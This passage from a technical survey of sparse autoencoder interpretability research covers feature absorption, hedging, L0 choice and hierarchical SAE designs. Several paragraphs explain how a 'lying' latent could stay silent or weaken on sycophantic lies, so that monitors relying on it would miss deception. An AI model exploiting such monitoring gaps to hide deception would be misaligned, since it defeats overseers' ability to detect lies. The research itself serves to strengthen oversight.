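This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so gradient descent can keep lowering it until absorption is complete. The proof uses a penalty that ignores the lengths of the latents' directions. Templeton and colleagues used a loss that includes those lengths. With that loss, the saving is smaller, from 1.1 to about 1.04, but the loss still falls as $\delta$ rises.

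The proof covers only SAEs of this form, so Chanin and colleagues also trained some on artificial data. They gave an SAE with four latents a mixture of four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, in a fifth of the examples containing the second, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

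Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent still fired weakly alongside the child's, at 0.22 instead of 1, and stopped firing only when the parent was weaker than usual. Some absorption remained even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps a fixed average number of latents active. With that average fixed, an SAE that uses one fewer latent for one concept can use one more to reconstruct something else.

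### First letters in Gemma

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues chose a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then searched for the matching latent in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

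In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

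To test whether the model uses that contribution, they set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the letter S fell, compared with the average for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from this latent, the effect almost disappeared. The latent for the word "short" therefore contained the information that the word starts with S.

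Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases. A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the letter's main latents activate, and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that are absorbed. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and it varied widely between letters. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

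The effect of width fits the derivation, because a parent can lose cases only to children that have their own latents, and a wider dictionary gives more children their own latents. The measured rates are probably too low, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The measure also stops at layer 17, because the model has moved the spelling information to another token by about layer 18.

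Splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. In an SAE from layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants the letter in general can use both. Absorption leaves exceptions that are hard to predict from the latent's usual behaviour. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for latent 6510 would have no reason to suspect that it doesn't fire on "short".

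These experiments were about spelling and did not test whether a latent for lying has similar gaps. But the same argument applies whenever one concept is a special case of another and training rewards sparsity. If a dictionary has one latent for lying and another for sycophantic lies, the lying latent may fail to activate exactly when the model tells a sycophantic lie. Someone who monitored only the lying latent would then miss those lies, even if the model represented them as lies.

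### When the parent replaces its children

Sparsity can also favour the opposite outcome, in which the parent keeps its latent and the children lose theirs. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this code has a lower loss. In their model, a parent has direction $v$ and each child $i$ has direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ distinguishes that child and $\alpha$ scales the difference. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1. When $k$ children are active together, the activation is the sum of their directions, and each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$.

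If each child has its own latent, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$. If the dictionary has only the parent, a single latent firing at strength $k$ recovers the shared part. It misses the $k$ distinguishing parts, each of which adds $\alpha^2$ to the squared error, for a total cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

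With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 using the children and 1.05 using the parent, so the children are the better choice. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the parent is better because its loss is 1.25, compared with 1.50 for the children.

The threshold falls as more children are active together, from 0.5 for two towards 0.25 for very many. With one active child, using the parent is never better, because it gives a loss of $\lambda + \alpha^2$, while using the child gives $\lambda$. The theory therefore applies best where siblings occur together, like fruits in a recipe. It applies much less to an activation for the word "beagle", which presumably involves only one breed.

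Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the parent latent replaces the child latents. This is nearly the reverse of its meaning in Chanin and colleagues' work, where the child latent fires and the parent latent fails to fire when it should. The separate child latents in HiPACE, each of which already includes $v$, are very close to complete absorption in Chanin's sense. "Parent coding" is a clearer name for the replacement Zhang and colleagues describe, and it reserves "absorption" for Chanin's meaning.

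In the synthetic tests, Zhang and colleagues varied the family size and $\alpha^2$ over 30 combinations, computed the cost of both codes on 20,000 samples each, and noted where the parent code began to have the lower cost on at least half the samples. The formula predicted this crossover to within 15% every time. This agreement mostly just confirms the algebra, because the test computes the same two costs that the formula compares. Training real SAEs on the synthetic data was a harder test, and 12 of 16 came close to the predicted crossover. The other four, all with the largest families, kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between the children.

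The language-model test used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning. For each family, it measured how much better the SAE's directions matched the family's shared direction than the directions of its individual members. If the theory is right, this gap should be smaller where the threshold is higher. After allowing for family size, the correlation between gap and threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families it was −0.61 and −0.91, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce it.

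These strong correlations are weak evidence for the formula. With family size held fixed, the threshold depends only on $\alpha$. The correlations therefore show that an SAE has a less distinct shared direction for families whose members differ more from one another, which one might expect without the formula. The SAEs also had a fixed number of active latents instead of a penalty $\lambda$, and the threshold used family size in place of the number of active children.

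Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, based on how often the words in a family share the same most active latent. The test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They attribute the failure to the effect of family size on that measure. They developed the successful measure afterwards, then tried it on the new families. Steering didn't separate the levels either, since adding the parent direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount as adding a child direction.

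### Too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for the child. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that the parent latent isn't clean even when the dictionary is too small to have a latent for the child.

Their simplest case has one latent and two features, where the child occurs in 20% of the parent's cases and never without the parent. Suppose that the latent fires at the same strength in all of these cases and adds $p + ac$, where $a$ is an amount of the child's direction. The average squared error is

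$$0.8\,a^2 + 0.2\,(1 - a)^2$$

A clean parent latent ($a = 0$) has an error of 0.20, while the lowest error is 0.16, at $a = 0.2$. The latent does best by always including a little of the child, which makes it slightly wrong every time instead of badly wrong one time in five. The SAE they trained did much the same, mixing in the child's direction at about a quarter of the parent's share. They call this feature hedging.

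A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the clean one. Hedging can also happen without a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one picks up some of the other. A strong enough penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. If the features occur together less often than chance, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty has no effect.

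| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reward for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One feature has none |
| Damage to the parent latent | Silent on the child's cases | Direction tilts towards the child |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained it further alongside an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents had carried parts of features that the new latents now represent, they should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the amount expected from random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at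 65,536, the largest size they tried.

In a separate example, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on stylesheet files in the code of web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets and other files. The broad "rel" latent had included part of the direction for stylesheets, its most common specific case.

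Hedging tilts the direction that makes a latent fire and the direction the latent adds in the same way, so the two would match just as closely in hedged latents. This weakens an argument in HiPACE, where Zhang and colleagues rule out hedging as an explanation because the two directions nearly match, with a median cosine of 0.94.

Training a smaller SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, so it isn't enough to get a clean latent for a broad concept. Nested architectures meant to prevent absorption face the same trade-off, because their inner levels are small dictionaries.

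### Too few active latents

Hedging can also occur when the dictionary has enough latents but uses too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

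They then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with a dictionary of the true features, also restricted to five active latents on average. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the true dictionary had 4.88. So a researcher who chose the one with the lower reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller example with five features, they initialized an SAE with the true features and lowered L0 only from 2 to 1.8, and its latents still became mixtures of features.

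The mixtures follow correlations in the data, so each latent gains some of the features that often occur with its own and a negative amount of those that rarely do. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Steering with such a latent would change several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur in ordinary text. So a successful steering experiment is poor evidence that the latent represents one concept at one level.

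In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average similarity between the latents' directions, which should rise when latents mix in the same features. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200, across more than a hundred tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching experiments had L0s between 35 and 44. The right value for GPT-2 Small may well be different, but a low L0 could partly explain the combinations in those dictionaries.

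The figure of 200 is a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong. The measure also relies on true features being nearly perpendicular. If they form tight clusters, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, a correct dictionary would contain many similar directions and score badly.

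There may also be no single correct L0, because the best setting evidently depends on the concept. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, also on Gemma 2 2B, the best latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest settings. The SAEs were of different kinds, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

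### What the loss function decides

Retraining an SAE with more latents or a different L0 doesn't change the network, so if a broad latent for lying breaks into narrow ones, the network hasn't started to divide lies more finely. The number of latents for a concept and the dictionary size at which a broad latent disappears therefore depend on the SAE's settings as well as the network. Gaps in a parent latent are also no evidence about the network's own categories. Gemma represents "short" as a word that starts with S even if latent 6510 doesn't activate on it.

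The experiments established this about "short" with a probe, which found the information in the activations, and an intervention, which showed that the model used it. They didn't rely on the latent's apparent meaning.

An inactive latent for lying therefore gives an overseer weak evidence that the model is being honest. An active latent for one narrow kind of lie is some evidence that the model represents that kind, but it doesn't show that the model represents it separately from lying in general. A probe trained on examples of lies avoids the sparsity penalty, but whoever chose the examples determined its level of detail.

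## Can one dictionary hold several levels at once?

An overseer might want one latent for lying in general and others for particular kinds of lie. Training several SAEs of different sizes takes a lot of compute and doesn't solve the problem, because small dictionaries mix narrow concepts into their broad latents, and the broad latents in large dictionaries miss some of the cases they should cover. Several research groups have changed the training so that a single dictionary contains both broad and narrow latents.

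### Nested dictionaries

The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls and described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). Its latents have a fixed order. The first 2,048 form a small dictionary, the first 6,144 form a larger one that includes it, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full 65,536.

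The encoder computes the latents' strengths once and keeps only the strongest, as in a BatchTopK SAE. The decoder then rebuilds the activation five times, using only the latents in one of the nested dictionaries each time. The loss adds up the five errors:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing.

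To see how this discourages absorption, suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" comes later. As before, let the activation for "short" be $p + c$, the parent's direction plus the child's. The smallest dictionary has no child latent to add $p$ in the parent's place, so its squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires, since only $c$ is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Training therefore favors keeping the parent latent active on "short".

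The protection is weaker against partial absorption. If the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ instead of 1, the error in the smallest dictionary is $1 + \delta^2$. At $\delta = 0.2$ the error is only 1.04, so a small drop in the parent's strength barely raises it.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with a known tree of features. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents stopped activating when their children were present, while in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active. This was an easy test because, with 20 latents in a 20-dimensional space, the features did not have to share directions.

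They then trained SAEs on a four-layer model that had been trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and also a latent for female names that fired on both.

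The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40 and 65,536 latents in each SAE.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Bussmann and colleagues also tested how well a classifier performed using only the most relevant latent, in 35 tasks involving professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. The Matryoshka SAE beat the BatchTopK SAE at every sparsity, and beat all six alternatives when few latents were active. It also separated concepts better. For instance, a classifier trained on biased data might label someone a nurse because she is a woman. Removing the latents for gender improved such classifiers more when the latents came from a Matryoshka SAE.

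The Matryoshka SAE had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% more time to train. At higher L0s, the worse reconstruction hardly affected the language model's predictions. On their own, the inner dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs of the same sizes. Composition also decreased but did not disappear. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions, compared with 55% for the ordinary SAE.

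A test on a model trained only on chess games counts against the design. Researchers could check latents against the actual positions of the pieces, and the Matryoshka SAE did about as well as its competitors at low L0s and somewhat worse at high ones. Chess positions may have less hierarchy to recover than English words do, but this was the only test on a trained network in which the relevant properties were known in advance and went beyond spelling or a handful of labels.

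### Reducing absorption without levels

Nesting isn't the only way to reduce absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep a single flat dictionary and add a penalty for spreading one concept over several similar latents. The name stands for cross-sample consistency regularization. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ with the most similar direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\big)$$

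to the loss, averaged over latents. Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative), and $Z_i$ lists the strengths of latent $i$ over a whole batch of inputs.

Suppose a feature occurs at strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent handles them all, its list of activations has Euclidean length $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents handle 50 each, the total length is $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1. The usual sparsity penalty is the same in both cases, because it treats each input separately.

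In five training runs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 100, the average absorption rate was 0.066 with this penalty, 0.191 with ordinary BatchTopK and 0.036 with Matryoshka. Reconstruction was as good as with BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a certain condition, which held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar. That would be a serious drawback if Bricken and colleagues are right that true features come in tight clusters. The method also doesn't identify which latents are broad and which are narrow.

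### Picking latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder reads the strength of every latent directly from the activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents in sequence. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder $r$ (after subtracting a fixed offset). It then finds the latent whose direction, scaled to length 1, has the largest dot product with $r$, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

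$$j = \arg\max_i\, d_i \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$$

These two steps repeat until the chosen number of latents is active. After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent has to capture something else. If "animal" comes first, the remainder might contain what distinguishes a dog from other animals.

This suits what Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality, where concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions but concepts at the same level may overlap. They tested SAEs on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs merged the children's directions with their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but gave siblings negatively correlated directions. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations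 as long as the siblings were not too similar.

It also reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Users can add more latents after training without ever increasing the error. But Costa and colleagues present the design as a tool for one kind of structure and caution that it may work poorly on flat or entangled representations.

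In language models, this design has so far done badly on absorption and splitting, the problems it might have been expected to solve. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained one on GPT-2 Small in *Tree SAE*, and it had more of both than an ordinary Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input. Its latents were also harder to interpret, although its reconstruction was the best of any design they tried.

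This may be partly because matching pursuit is greedy. Suppose the dictionary contains both the parent's direction $p$ and the absorbed direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the activation is $p + c$. The activation's dot product is 1 with $p$ and about 1.41 with the absorbed direction. Matching pursuit therefore picks the absorbed direction, which leaves no residual, so the parent latent does not fire. Subtracting what is already explained helps only if the dictionary has learned separate directions.

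### What makes two latents parent and child?

None of these designs specifies which latents are parents of which others. Researchers usually infer this afterwards from co-activation, calling latent A the parent of latent B if A is active nearly every time B is. Cao and colleagues show that this inference can be badly wrong.

One of their latents fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and is active whenever any of three narrower latents is active. Two of these cover particular kinds of time words, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent is also weakly active. A test based on co-activation alone would therefore classify political parties as a kind of time. Very common latents cause even more trouble. One fires on about 20% of tokens, has no discernible meaning, and by this test is the parent of a great many others.

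Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition about directions. They train a probe to detect when the child latent fires and use the probe's direction $d^*$ as the child concept's true direction. The score for a pair is

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}})$$

It is high only if both latents push the reconstruction towards the child concept. The political latent fails because the time latent contributes almost nothing to it.

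Directions alone aren't enough to identify a latent's parent either. For the Monday latent, a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches the probe better than the time latent does. The prefix latent isn't a plausible parent, and co-activation rules it out.

The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges latents in two or four layers and gives each latent a parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root. A latent can fire only if its parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors for the top layer alone, the top two layers, and so on. Training periodically moves latents that never fire to parents with large unexplained errors.

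On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. They also had many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions, but this comparison somewhat favors Tree SAEs because their training is designed to produce such pairs. Some assigned pairs still failed the direction test, and Cao and colleagues report that the rigid structure leaves many latents unused. Because a child in a Tree SAE can't fire without its parent, their co-activation isn't evidence of a hierarchy in the network.

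### Testing the hierarchies

Absorption scores for first letters show whether a broad latent has gaps, but not whether the whole dictionary forms a sensible hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tests six SAE designs for such a hierarchy on image data. The activations came from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, DINOv2, trained on images alone, and the multimodal model Gemma 4 E2B. The SAEs had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active at a time.

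Two of the designs are Matryoshka SAEs. One nests dictionaries of increasing size, as Bussmann and colleagues did. The other always draws on the full dictionary but rebuilds the activation from the 64 strongest latents, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. EWG-SAE divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. H-SAE has a fixed two-level structure of 361 parents, each with its own dictionary of 16 children. The other two designs are a Top-K SAE and a matching pursuit SAE.

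Only H-SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues had to build a graph for each of the others. For CLIP and DINOv2, they recorded which latents fired on 500,000 images and dropped any that fired on fewer than 20. They drew a link from $p$ to $c$ when

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\ p,\,c \text{ both active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)} \ge 0.9$$

where $a_c(x)$ is the strength of latent $c$ on image $x$. In other words, $p$ had to be active for at least 90% of the child's total activity. They then removed top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, latents with an enormous number of children, and links that merely skipped a generation. A separate set of 500,000 images served to test the result.

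| Property of a good hierarchy | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Children are narrower than parents | How often a child's images resemble one another more than its parent's images do |
| Siblings belong together | Similarity between the images that activate different children of a parent |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as strong | How often this holds when both are active |
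| Parents come with details | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

In a test on the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the measure of narrowness gave the right order for 94% of the links.

The graphs for CLIP differed greatly in size and depth. The figures are averages over three training runs.

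| Design | Latents in graph | Parents | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The ordinary Top-K SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents formed a hierarchy in which the children were mostly narrower than their parents and siblings were related. But an active parent seldom had an active child, and their activation strengths were poorly matched. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

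The Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes had less absorption, but its latents were mostly vague, and child latents were narrower than their parents no more often than chance would predict. The settings may have contributed, because hedging is worst in very small dictionaries and this SAE's smallest dictionary had only 96 latents, compared with 2,048 in the Gemma experiments of Bussmann and colleagues.

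Nested sparsity worked best. In one of its hierarchies, a latent for birds divides into several kinds, and chickens divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also fall under birds, presumably because of their wings. Another hierarchy groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool", which makes sense only because of the English word, which CLIP learned from captions. However, the extra depth is less impressive than it looks, because children were clearly narrower than their parents at the top of the graph but hardly at all further down. About 1,700 latents also fired on so many of the same images as a sibling that they might be near-duplicates.

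Although H-SAE satisfied the co-activation requirements by design, its hierarchy had little meaning. Parents such as "kitchens and living rooms" were fairly coherent, but many of their children had no recognisable theme, so by this measure the children were usually broader than their parents. The matching pursuit SAE produced no graph on CLIP, probably because its latents rarely fire together with others that have similar directions. Linking its latents in a different way did produce a graph, but the children were almost never narrower than their parents.

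The two Matryoshka designs also remained vulnerable to what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a parent stays active but weakens as its child gets stronger. Every design with a graph had many families in which this happened. One would expect this if nested training penalizes a silent parent much more than a slightly weakened one, as the $\delta^2$ term suggests, although these SAEs differ in other ways from that simple calculation. For monitoring, a weakened latent can be nearly as bad as a silent one, because an alarm with a fixed threshold might miss it.

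Except for H-SAE, the evaluation relies on the co-activation criterion that Cao and colleagues criticise. It also can't include fully absorbed pairs, because a parent that doesn't activate on its child's cases is never linked to that child. The scores therefore describe only families that were not fully absorbed. Changing the threshold had little effect on the ranking of the designs.

### What lies between latents

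A concept might also match no single latent in a dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. The inputs on which two or more latents all fire may fit a concept that none of those latents fits alone. Ordering these sets by inclusion gives a lattice, in which one set can lie inside several others, just as the Golden Gate Bridge belongs under both tourist attractions and transport.

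In an SAE with ReLU, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The overlap of the regions where several latents fire is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that an overlap can exactly isolate a concept only if no other examples lie within the smallest convex region around the concept's examples. If the activations for beagles lay in the middle of those for other dogs, no overlap could pick out "dogs other than beagles".

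Within that limit, overlaps can be much more precise than single latents. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with the best single latent to 0.887 with an overlap of seven. Adding latents doesn't always help, because each one can also exclude some genuine examples. A single latent in a Top-K SAE gave the best result for 12 of the 15 image and text concepts tested.

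The tests on Gemma 2 2B used 36 SAEs and about 169,000 tokens. One latent fires on forms of "add" and another on verbs related to sorting, and their overlap contains "add", "insert" and "delete". A simple rule describes this overlap with an F1 of 0.94. But only 31% of overlaps had a rule that scored above 0.7, and some had no apparent meaning even though their latents often fired together. So a dictionary can express levels that no single latent represents, but most overlaps are not concepts that people could name.

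A latent's description can fail after passing a test on new examples. The latent that best covers words starting with "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, because the latent seems to represent a "b" at or near the start of a word. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a related mismatch for whole sets of active latents, which did not change in step with controlled changes in a text's meaning.

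The results were worse still for human hierarchies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 58,104 pairs of concepts in which one contains the other, such as words starting with "s" and words starting with "st". For each concept, they found the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of its cases. The narrower concept's latent fired on a strict subset of the broader one's inputs in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both concepts had the same latent. Words starting with "tw" ended up under the latent for "w" instead of "t".

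They found more order when they started from the latents. When most of the inputs that activated one latent also activated another fairly specific latent, the second represented a genuine broader category 70% of the time, as news media is for CNN. However, 87% of the contained latents lay inside something much less specific.

### Does nested training discover levels or impose them?

The designer of a Matryoshka SAE chooses how many nested dictionaries it has and how large each one is. Bussmann and colleagues varied both. Three dictionaries gave better reconstruction than five, but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption than five, but clearly worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents. Drawing the sizes at random for every batch gave results similar to fixed sizes or slightly worse.

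The benefit evidently doesn't depend on where the boundaries are placed, so the broad latents are not just by-products of a cut-off at 2,048. This is also a reason to doubt that the levels match real divisions in Gemma, since these results give no evidence that it has five levels or any other particular number. The tests measured absorption, probing and reconstruction, none of which would reveal a natural gap between levels.

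Designers can also choose how strongly an SAE preserves broad latents by changing the weights on its nested dictionaries. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each dictionary in proportion to the number of latents it added, the smaller dictionaries counted for less. Reconstruction improved, but absorption got worse.

However, designers can't impose meaningful levels at will. Grandien and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with six nested sizes and got a graph with essentially two levels. H-SAE had a perfect two-level structure, but its child features lacked a theme. An ordinary Top-K SAE, with no nesting, contained hundreds of sensible feature families. At least some of the hierarchy therefore seems to come from the activations.

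Even that inference needs care, because the shape of the data can produce what looks like a hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points, none of which was a special case of another. The regions that the latents assigned to inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of the clusters further out, compared with 70% to 73% in the other direction. From the latents alone, someone might have concluded that the inner clusters were the parents.

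First letters are the strongest evidence that a Matryoshka SAE can discover a level the model already has. Probes and interventions had already shown that Gemma represents and uses first letters, and a Matryoshka SAE recovers them with few gaps. Nobody has done a comparable check for intermediate levels. One could train several Matryoshka SAEs with different boundaries, see whether the same intermediate latents keep appearing, and then test whether the model uses them.

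The nested loss puts a latent in the smallest dictionary if it greatly reduces the reconstruction error, which favours common features over broad ones. Bussmann and colleagues found that the earlier latents fire more often. Lying is broad but probably rare in ordinary text, so its latent might appear only in the last and largest group, along with the latents for particular kinds of lie. Nested training doesn't prevent absorption within a group, because no smaller dictionary has to reconstruct activations using the parent latent without its children. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore have a complete latent for words that start with S and still have gaps in its latent for lying.

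## What if a concept is continuous and has no levels?

Nested dictionaries suit a concept that divides into kinds and then into narrower kinds, as dogs divide into breeds such as beagles. The values of a quantity are ordered instead, so 21 degrees lies between 20 and 22 but isn't a special case of a broader temperature. If a network represents a quantity along a curve, an SAE can divide that curve into a few long stretches or many short ones. A larger dictionary may then seem to contain finer concepts when it only divides the same curve into shorter stretches.

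### Counting characters

The best-studied case is the number of characters since the last line break. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model continuing such text has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

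In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". If the text is about element 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46. If it is about element 13, "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the line has to break first. The model receives only a list of token numbers, so it can't see the margin as a person can. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

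If the observable $X$ is the chance of a line break, no single level of detail is right for the whole line. Near the start, almost any word fits, so a rough character count is enough. At 42 characters, a difference of two determines whether "aluminum" and its full stop fit.

### Why a curve is a good code

The simplest code, one direction with a strength proportional to the count, has three problems. Neighbouring counts have to differ by more than the noise, so the vector for 1 must be longer than the noise, and the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as that. Networks also rescale their activations between layers, which removes much of the information in a vector's length. Finally, a single direction makes counts difficult to compare. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare vectors by dot products. On one direction, the dot product of count $i$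 and line width $k$ is proportional to $ik$, which rises steadily as $i$ increases and has no peak when $i$ is close to $k$.

The opposite extreme is to give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. This takes 150 dimensions, and it makes 42 no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a small counting error does as much damage as a large one.

A circle avoids most of these problems. Put count $i$ at the angle $i\theta$:

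$$v_i = (\cos i\theta,\ \sin i\theta)$$

All the vectors now have the same length, and neighbours are similar. A linear map can also rotate the circle. If an attention head rotates the counts forward by $\epsilon$ steps and compares them with the line width, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

This peaks when the line is $\epsilon$ characters short of its limit, which is the signal the model needs. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do much the same with the real curve. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would barely distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

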